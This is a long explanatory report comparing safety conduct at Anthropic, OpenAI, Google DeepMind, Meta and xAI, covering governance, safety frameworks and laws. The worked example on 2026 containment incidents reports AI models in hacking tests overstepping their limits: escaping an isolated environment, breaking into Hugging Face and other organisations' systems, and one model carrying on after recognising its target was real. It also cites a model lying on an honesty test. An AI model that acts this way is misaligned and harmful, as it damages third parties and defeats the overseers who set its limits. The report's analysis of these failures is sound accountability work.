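# How American frontier AI labs differ in safety conduct, and whether the differences last

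## The five American labs, their safety promises and the laws behind them

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable available at the time. The five American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their models write software, do research and carry out long computer tasks unattended, and the same abilities could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's network. All five labs have publicly promised to test their models for such dangers and to hold a model back if they cannot make it safe enough. Their safety conduct, meaning what they do about the risks rather than what they promise, has differed a good deal. Until January 2026 the promises were almost entirely voluntary in the United States. Some are now legally binding, though the companies mostly choose the wording themselves.

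### Who owns and controls the labs

Whether a safety promise holds under pressure depends partly on who has the last word over a release, and the five companies differ here.

- Anthropic makes the Claude models. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 as a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' returns. Amazon and Google are large investors. Under the structure that Anthropic announced in 2023, a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can choose a majority of the board. The trustees can therefore change who runs Anthropic, but they have no veto over a particular model.
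- OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models. It began as a nonprofit in 2015. Since a restructuring in October 2025 the business has been OpenAI Group PBC, under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. California's attorney general cleared the change on conditions, and Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico, lists among them a committee that reviews each model's safety and security. That committee can order OpenAI to hold back a release, a more direct power than Anthropic's trustees have.
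- Google DeepMind makes the Gemini models. It is a division of Google LLC, which belongs to the listed company Alphabet. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes through a special class of shares.
- Meta Platforms Inc., the owner of Facebook and Instagram, makes the Llama models and, more recently, the Muse models. Mark Zuckerberg is its chairman and chief executive and holds most of the votes, so he can replace any director who disagrees with him.
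- xAI makes Grok. Elon Musk founded it in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a status it gave up the following year. It is now part of SpaceX, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, noted. Musk runs SpaceX and has long held most of its votes.

At Google, Meta and xAI, the founders can outvote everyone else, and no outside trust or nonprofit has authority over them. Their control is weak evidence of how the labs behave, since a founder can also impose caution quickly.

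### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a published document in which a lab sets out which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model shows them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, including all five labs, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, first proposed such frameworks.

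Suppose a lab is close to finishing a new model. Its framework already contains a threat model, which describes a plausible way the AI could lead to a catastrophe. In this example, someone with a science degree but no weapons experience uses the AI to make a known pathogen. From the threat model the lab derives a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the AI would make this possible and stronger safeguards are required. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, High, in biology if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did.

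Next the lab tests the model. It may ask the model questions that biologists helped write, or run an uplift trial, which compares novices who attempt parts of the work with the model's help to novices who attempt them without it. The testers need to draw out everything the model can do. If it refuses every question about pathogens, they learn little about what a thief could get from it after removing the refusals.

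If the model crosses the threshold, the lab must put two kinds of safeguard in place. One kind keeps users from reaching the dangerous ability, for example by training the model to refuse and filtering what it writes. The other protects the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the filters. The lab releases the model if it judges the remaining risk low enough; otherwise it waits and improves the safeguards. At its upper level, Critical, OpenAI must apply safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

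Labs release a model with a system card, which some call a model card, that reports the tests, risks and safeguards for that model. An outsider needs both the card and the lab's earlier, more general framework to see whether the lab did what it had promised. Even then, the outsider relies heavily on the lab, which in most cases chose the tests, ran them and decided what counted as crossing a risk threshold.

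The five frameworks were never identical. METR compared the versions in force in December 2025:

| Lab | Dangers covered | Condition for halting development | Timetable for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber operations; autonomous AI research | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical threats; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Yes | Yes |
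| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; manipulation; AI research; misalignment (a model working against its developers' aims) | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological threats | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Malicious use, including weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control | No | No |

All five labs had a condition for halting a release. Some of these texts have since changed, and the third column is now the most out of date. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, judged in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development, as the San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

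### Promises the labs made together

On 21 July 2023 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection AI agreed to a list of voluntary commitments with the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September. xAI, which Musk had announced days before the first signing, was in neither group. The signatories promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find flaws before release (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and encourage outsiders to report vulnerabilities. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models could and could not do, research harms to society and apply AI to large social problems. The list contained no capability thresholds and no promise to stop development.

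The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, added both. Sixteen companies signed, including all five labs. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, has the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. xAI had only a draft by then. Each company had to set thresholds for intolerable risk in its framework, explain how it chose them, and describe what it would do if it reached one. The signatories promised, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. The text also repeats the White House list almost item by item, so xAI took on in 2024 most of what the other four had accepted a year earlier.

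An outsider can compare the five companies most fairly on these promises, since all five signed the same text. But the text lets each company define its own thresholds and allows approaches to "evolve" as long as the company explains the change publicly. It provides for no inspector and no penalty.

The federal government has since stayed with voluntary arrangements. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026); OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar ones in 2024. In June President Trump issued an executive order inviting companies to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release, according to a summary by the law firm King & Spalding. In August companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta accepted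 the resulting review scheme. The administration does not plan to publish the scheme's terms, as Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company has followed them.

On 29 September 2026 all five labs and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a further accord with Trump, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to assess them, and create a board committee to read the auditors' reports. At Google, Meta and xAI such a committee would be a new kind of check, although its members would answer to the same controlling shareholders. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Rugaber and colleagues report no penalty for breaking it.

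### SB 53: a law that enforces the company's own words

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first American law aimed at frontier AI. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

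SB 53 requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. The law doesn't fix any threshold, name a test or set a minimum safeguard, so it holds the company to a framework that the company writes itself.

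The law therefore gives cautious labs some reason to promise less. Suppose a lab releases a model that can help a novice make a pathogen. If its framework promised never to do so without certain filters, and it skipped them, it has broken the law. If its framework promised only to "consider" filters, and it considered them but released the model without them, it has probably complied. A lab can also rewrite its framework, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

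Defenders of SB 53 see its flexibility as a strength. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the companies hold most of the expertise and that rules written too early could entrench bad practice. It says SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions and requires them to disclose evidence that governments can check and lawmakers can use to write later laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules.

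The disclosure duties are more concrete. With each new frontier model, a large developer must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card with that content meets the requirement. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. It also must not punish safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities.

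No official approves the framework or repeats the tests. Companies send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, and report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them. Only the attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. For the smallest company subject to the heavier duties, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

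The same analysis shows that legislators narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The effect became visible in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. KQED found that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below the $1 billion that counts as catastrophic. KQED also says the law expressly exempts the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but this is less clear from the statute. The exemption covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack.

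California Attorney General Rob Bonta then sued OpenAI over the attack in November 2026, using older state laws. The front page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance statutes and does not mention SB 53. Bonta alleges, among other things, that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on any of these claims.

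### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 closely follows California's law. Large developers must publish a framework and adhere to it, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. The two laws differ mainly in who checks compliance. New York's Department of Financial Services gets broad power to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so it may eventually require more of a framework than California does.

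New York's original RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and lets the attorney general sue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. That article lists fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the firm's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives a cap of $1 million per violation. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

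The European Union's AI Act goes further than any of the state laws. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and are heaviest for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must assess and reduce those risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to show compliance. Signing it is voluntary, and the five labs have responded differently.

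Signatories write a framework and a report on each model, as in California, but they send both to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public may see only summaries. The code also sets some rules for the content. Measure 4.1, which METR quotes, requires measurable risk levels and at least one level that the model has not yet reached. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

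### California's proposals of November 2026

California may soon stop letting AI companies set their own safety standards. On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for the state to set baseline safety standards for all AI developers and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), also covers two laws that Newsom had recently signed. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors.

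The recommendations are not law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Until the legislature acts, SB 53 remains the law in California, and each lab there is held to the framework it wrote.

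## How to tell a lasting difference between labs from a passing one

When one lab keeps a promise that another breaks, the difference may be a stable trait or a passing episode. A stable trait recurs over time, appears in several kinds of conduct and persists when pressures and leaders change. A passing episode has a particular cause, such as a rushed launch, one executive or a badly configured test, and ends when that cause is gone. Only a stable trait helps predict how a lab will handle its next model. To tell them apart, an outsider can compare similar cases, identify the kind of failure, grade the evidence and then test whether the difference lasts.

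### Match the cases

Two labs are comparable when they had the same obligation in the same period, with models of similar ability and similar numbers of users.

The obligation matters most, because the labs have promised different things. In the frameworks METR compared in December 2025, Anthropic's covered autonomous AI research and Meta's did not. If neither lab had tested a new model's ability to do AI research, only Anthropic would have broken a promise, although the danger would have been the same. So counting broken promises makes labs that promise little look better. The Seoul commitments avoid this problem because all five labs promised to produce a safety framework by the same date.

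The period matters when comparing labs because the rules have tightened. In 2025, a large developer that released a frontier model in California without a safety report broke at most a voluntary promise. Since January 2026, doing so would violate SB 53. The model's ability and user numbers also matter, because a lab with a weak model faces few hard decisions, and people have few chances to misuse a model that is little used.

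### Name the kind of failure

Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, draws on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' policies. She sorts recent cases into evading the rules, ignoring them and changing them. With lateness added, there are four kinds of failure:

- Late: the lab does what it promised, but after the deadline. Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after it had made the model available, as Fortune (2025) reported.
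- Ignored: the lab does not do it. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing any safety tests, according to Fortune (2025).
- Read narrowly: the lab argues that its rule does not apply. In February 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cybersecurity. Critics said its framework then required safeguards against the model working against its developers. OpenAI replied that the rule covered only models that could also work alone for long periods, as Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, recounts.
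- Openly rewritten: the lab changes the rule and says so. Anthropic dropped its central pause commitment in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its RSP.

The categories overlap. A lab that has ignored a duty can still fulfil it later, so the label depends on the date of the judgement. xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing that limit, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to such a model. Gallagher counts this as ignoring the rule, but xAI's defence relied on reading the rule narrowly. Which label fits depends on whether the rule's wording supports the exception.

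These categories should be kept apart because they are evidence of different things. A late document may only mean that the safety team was understaffed. Openly rewriting a commitment doesn't formally break it, so a count of violations leaves it out, yet it can reduce protection far more than a late document does. But outsiders can see the change and object. Gallagher considers Anthropic's rewriting the most important of her cases because current laws do nothing to prevent it.

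### Grade the evidence

Evidence about the labs runs roughly from strong to weak as follows:

1. A company's own document, or a court's finding.
2. A report by outside investigators who had access to the company's records.
3. Press reports that name their sources or quote documents.
4. Press reports that rest on unnamed people.
5. An allegation, whether in a lawsuit or from a critic.

A company's document ranks this high only for what the company admits in it, and an admission can be incomplete. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face and said that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. Five weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) added that one of its teams had seen an agent get forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July had not known how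 significant what the team had seen was. Someone who read only the July statement would have thought OpenAI's monitoring was better than it was.

A single article can contain evidence of varying strength. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes Meta's confirmation that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service. It also relays a report by The Information, based on unnamed sources, that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it altered the other company's systems. The break-in is well established because Meta confirmed it, while the two details from unnamed sources are less certain.

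Allegations get the lowest grade even when an official makes them, as California's attorney general did in his suit against OpenAI. A company's silence does not raise that grade. Several experts told Nolan that the models in the Hugging Face incident appeared to have reached OpenAI's Critical level, and OpenAI did not directly answer the question. But Tyler Johnson, the Midas Project's founder and one of those critics, accepted that the framework's wording left room for dispute.

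### Apply four tests of a stable trait

*Does it recur over time?* Critics questioned the same OpenAI safeguard in February 2026 and again in July. OpenAI's defence in February was that the model could not work alone for long, which is harder to argue for models that operated for days. This is some evidence of recurrence, though both complaints are allegations and they came within half a year of each other. If the lab met the same duty on the next few occasions without anyone forcing it to, that would be evidence against a lasting trait. Differences can also reverse quickly. In one safety index, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh between editions, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

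A generally careless lab should be careless in more than one area: its documents, its testing, its response to harm and its treatment of staff who object. If all the trouble comes from one product, the product is the likelier explanation. Good conduct elsewhere is evidence against general carelessness if it required a sacrifice from the lab, such as delaying a profitable release. Publishing a document on time requires little sacrifice.

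*Does the difference hold under the same pressure that moves other labs?* All five labs compete for customers, investors and computing power. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's RSP, describing "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If a cautious lab gives way when its rivals do, that counts against its caution being a lasting trait. For example, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened their pause promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes the same four labs retreating from earlier bans on military use. But a lab that replaces a strict rule with a moderate one may still be stricter than the rest, so the comparison has to cover where each lab ended up as well as which way it moved.

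*Does it survive a change of leaders or owners?* If a lab's conduct changes within months of a new chief executive or owner taking over, the earlier conduct probably depended on the previous one. The five labs offer little evidence on this. xAI became part of SpaceX, but Musk still runs it. OpenAI changed its corporate form in October 2025 but kept Sam Altman as chief executive. The result is "untested" for any lab that has had no real change of control. A difference that passes the other tests can still be used to predict conduct while the same people are in charge.

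### What distorts the comparison

The most serious distortion is disclosure bias. Labs that look for their own failures and publish them have longer records of failure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangerous abilities. The other four had few failures of that kind to report because they reported so little testing.

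Outside testing has the same effect. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). That number depends both on how the models behaved and on the institute having tested them. In September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents as it introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). A simple count of incidents would make OpenAI's record look worse that week, even though its reporting had improved.

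Size also distorts the count. Suppose two chatbots each give a dangerous answer once in a million conversations. One has 500 million conversations a day and gives 500 such answers, while the other has 5 million and gives five. They are equally safe per conversation, but journalists will find far more examples from the larger one. The larger one also does more harm in total, so both the rate and the total are worth knowing, but the rate is the better guide to how careful the lab was.

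Conversely, a lab may have a clean record simply because its models are too weak to trigger its commitments. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to reach High for cybersecurity, so before February 2026 nobody could know whether OpenAI would apply the safeguards that this level requires. A lab can truthfully say that it has never broken its promise to pause if its models trail the best by a year, or if its tests are too weak to show that a model has crossed the threshold.

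### A worked example: the containment incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had got into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies were measuring how well their models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards off.

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of an environment meant to isolate them and entered Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and published an account without knowing whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. It connected the breach to its models on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July. It later quarantined the main model involved and delayed some training.

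*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own past test runs and found six in which Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The earliest incident was in April. The models had not broken out of their test environment, which Anthropic ran with Irregular, an outside testing company. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left an internet connection open. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access and that everything was a simulation. One older model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest model stopped.

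The same fault at Irregular had affected other labs, which makes this an unusually well-matched comparison. Irregular told the affected labs in late July, and they went public over the following seven weeks (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*).

| Lab | What its models entered because of the fault at Irregular | Public confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Systems of three organisations | 30 July |
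| OpenAI | One website | By 7 August |
| Meta | Another company's service | By 6 August |
| Google | Systems of three companies | 18 September |

In the week of OpenAI's announcement, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and warned that this did not show that the other labs had avoided them. (Anthropic had not yet published its three incidents, but one of its models had escaped from an isolated system in an earlier test.) On 7 August Irregular declined to say whether more of its clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). By 18 September, Meta and Google, two of the three American labs that were silent at the end of July, had confirmed incidents. The third, xAI, does not appear in these accounts.

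A lab's silence is weak evidence that it has had no such incident, and would be proof only if labs always announced them. Suppose an outsider thinks a lab is 60% likely to have had an incident and, if it has, 50% likely to announce it. Out of 100 such labs, 60 have had an incident and 30 of those keep quiet. The 40 with nothing to report are also quiet, so 30 of the 70 silent labs have had an incident. The outsider's estimate for a silent lab should therefore fall only from 60% to 43%.

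xAI may therefore have had no incident, missed one or kept one quiet. It may also run fewer tests of this kind. A review like Anthropic's, with the number of runs searched, would be real evidence even if it found nothing.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), Google confirmed its incidents only after the Wall Street Journal approached it, and said it had not disclosed them because it did not consider them misalignment. Anthropic also judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but published them anyway. The two organisations it had managed to reach had noticed nothing, so it could probably have kept the matter quiet.

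In Google's favour, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that its models stopped after identifying the companies as real. Google's security team also contacted the companies affected, and SB 53 did not require a public report, so the delay broke no deadline. Still, three other labs with the same fault disclosed it within about two weeks, and Google had also published its Gemini 2.5 Pro model card late the year before. These delays suggest that slow disclosure may be a stable trait at Google, but they don't establish it, since both concern only what Google tells the public and not the rest of its conduct.

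The European Commission's response shows how disclosure can bring scrutiny. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), relaying Euronews, reports that the Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests and said the Commission was still assessing the replies. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether the Act covers incidents that happened during testing.

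These reports do not name Google or Meta as targets, although both had confirmed their incidents before the Commission's requests became public in October. The seriousness of the Hugging Face breach may explain the focus on OpenAI, but it does not explain why Anthropic is under scrutiny and Google, which had the same fault at the same vendor, apparently is not. Ranking the labs by number of investigations would put Anthropic below Google, partly because Anthropic searched its own records and published what it found.

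## Publishing safety documents on time: xAI's delayed framework

Of the five labs, only xAI missed the Seoul commitments' deadline for a safety framework. The framework was due by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025, and xAI had only an eight-page draft by then. It published a finished version on 20 August, 191 days late, and has since rewritten it twice. It has also published some of its reports on individual models on the day of release and others weeks later.

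### From the Seoul promise to a finished framework

xAI made the promise on 21 May 2024 and issued its draft on the day of the deadline. In it, xAI (2025) wrote that it expected the framework to apply to "future models not currently in development" and planned to release an updated version "within three months". It reissued the draft ten days later with the same wording.

The exception for models already in development was broad. In a later disclosure, xAI (2025) said that training for Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast and Grok Code Fast 1 began around September 2024, five months before the draft. Read literally, the draft did not apply to any of them. The first model on xAI's list that began training after the draft was Grok 4.1, which came out in November 2025.

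xAI was the slowest of the five American labs, but other signatories did worse. In a press release carried by EIN Presswire (2025), the Midas Project judged that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta and Mistral AI, had failed to keep every part of the promise. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list that already includes xAI's framework, names six signatories with no framework at all.

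By 10 May 2025, three months after the first draft, xAI had not published a new version, as Wiggers (2025) reported three days later in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*. Wiggers mistakenly placed the draft's February release at the Seoul summit, and Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, repeated the error. The Seoul summit took place in May 2024, and the February summit was in Paris. The error makes the draft look like an immediate response to the Seoul promise, when xAI had had almost nine months to write it.

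The finished framework came out 102 days after xAI's own deadline. xAI did not explain the delay in it.

### What xAI added and removed

The draft covered malicious use and loss of control, the two kinds of risk that xAI kept in its next two versions. Its thresholds were only examples of what the final framework might contain. According to Wiggers, the draft also did not explain how xAI would reduce the risks, although the Seoul commitments required this.

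In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, xAI (2025) filled part of this gap with two numerical limits. Before release, a system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on a private biology and chemistry test that xAI built with the biosecurity group SecureBio. It also had to lie less than half the time on the honesty test MASK. About a week after the framework, xAI's coding model exceeded the MASK limit.

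xAI's biology limit is based on how often the system answers dangerous questions with its safeguards in place, so a very capable model can pass if its filters block enough of them. A capability threshold such as OpenAI's High level depends instead on how much a model could help a novice. xAI's approach is useful because it tests the safeguards directly, but it shows little about what a thief could do with the model's weights. The limit is also fairly loose, since at an answer rate of 4%, a user who asked 50 restricted questions would get about two answers.

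The August framework was more specific about what the filters should block. xAI listed five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, including planning and getting around controls on supplies, and said it would block detailed help with each. xAI relied on training Grok to refuse to help with cyberattacks, because outside testers had found Grok weaker at hacking than a human professional.

xAI dated the next version 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect. It renamed the document a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework", close to the law's own term, and stated that it complied with the law. It also adopted the law's definition of a catastrophe, which is broader than the one it had used in August. The new commitments included periodic audits, a review of test results before release, and a check for catastrophic risks before extensive use of a model inside the company.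 Most of the rest repeats the August text word for word. In one sentence about a biology test, a footnote and a page number from the August edition have ended up in the middle of the text.

The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 is a much larger rewrite. xAI (2026) organised it around the four areas of risk in the European Union's Code of Practice: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. xAI now accepts that advanced models can give attackers meaningful help with hacking.

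| | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical limits for release | Two | The same two | None |
| Definition of a catastrophe | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | No figure |
| Promise to halt development if the risk is unacceptable | No | No | Yes |
| Timetable for full risk assessments | None | None | At least once a year |
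| Person or body named as able to halt a release | None | None | None |

The June version has the halting condition and testing timetable that METR found missing in December 2025. But xAI removed the numerical limits and the names of the tests it uses. The document mentions "risk tiers" without listing them and does not define acceptable risk.

The June text makes the framework harder to enforce because outsiders no longer have a published limit to compare with a model's MASK score. In 2025 anyone could compare the MASK limit with the score in a model's card and see that xAI had exceeded the limit.

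One possible innocent explanation is that xAI gave regulators the details privately, since the European code lets companies publish only summaries. But California requires the public framework to describe the company's approach to thresholds. The state has not yet settled how much detail that description needs, and Ziosi and colleagues list this among the choices it has to make in carrying out the law.

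### Who may halt a release

xAI has never named a person or committee with the power to stop a release. Since August 2025 it has assigned "risk owners" to reduce particular risks, and since December to audit compliance as well, but it does not say that they can veto a launch. The June version makes an acceptable level of risk a condition of release without saying who decides whether the risk is acceptable. It names no counterpart to OpenAI's safety committee, so in practice the decision falls to xAI's management and ultimately to Musk.

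The first two finished versions also allowed xAI to release a model despite a bad test result. xAI wrote that the expected benefits of a release might outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark. It gave the reasonable example of a model that is good at hacking, which might do more good than harm if only trusted defenders could use it. But the exception was not limited to such cases, and xAI did not say who could invoke it. xAI dropped this passage in June.

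### Late and missing reports at Google, OpenAI and xAI

In 2025 three of the five labs released a prominent model without its system card.

| Model | Release | Report | Delay | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days | The release was experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None planned | No end date | It was not a frontier model |
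| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days | xAI had tested it internally |

Google's explanation is weak. Calling a model experimental does not make it safer, and the public could already use it. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described the release as an apparent breach of Google's promises to the American and other governments.

OpenAI had a better argument. Outsiders learn little from a new card if the model has no dangerous abilities beyond those of a model the lab has already tested and reported on. But OpenAI decided for itself that this was true of GPT-4.1, and without a card, outsiders had less evidence for checking that judgment.

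xAI did not claim an exception. It said that it had carried out internal evaluations but gave no details, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The eventual report, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), shows why the details mattered. On a test of practical virology, Grok 4 scored between 60% and 71%, depending on the product, against 22% for human experts. xAI called biology its area of highest concern and said it had put filters for biological and chemical weapons on its products. For six weeks after the launch, outsiders had no such report from which to learn how capable the model was or what safeguards it had.

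A lab can also publish a card on time but leave out something it promised. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, written to meet SB 53, in which it promised to assign each new model a risk tier for each of four dangers, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the cards for OpenAI's next three major releases, from the GPT-5.6 preview in June to GPT-6 Astra in September, contained no tiers. The Midas Project alleges that these omissions broke the law at least three times.

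OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It had tested the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it said the newer document explains how its practices meet legal requirements. This answer is weak on loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess. Readers can easily verify from the cards that OpenAI omitted the tiers, but the claim that this was illegal remains an allegation.

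### Whether xAI was catching up

xAI was less than two years old when it issued its draft, and in late 2025 it did seem to be catching up. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) all bear the date of the model's release or an earlier one. The improvement did not last.

| Model | Release | Date on the card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
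| Grok Code Fast 1 | 28 August 2025 | 26 August 2025 | None |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | 19 September 2025 | None |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | None |
| Grok 4.20 | 17 February 2026 (beta) | 7 April 2026 | 49 days |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 days |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | Probably none |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | No card confirmed | Unknown |

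The figure of 49 days is approximate because the beta date for Grok 4.20 comes from a minor news site's article, *Grok 4.20 pushes xAI's truth-first bet*. But xAI's own *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) says the model was already available to the public through its apps.

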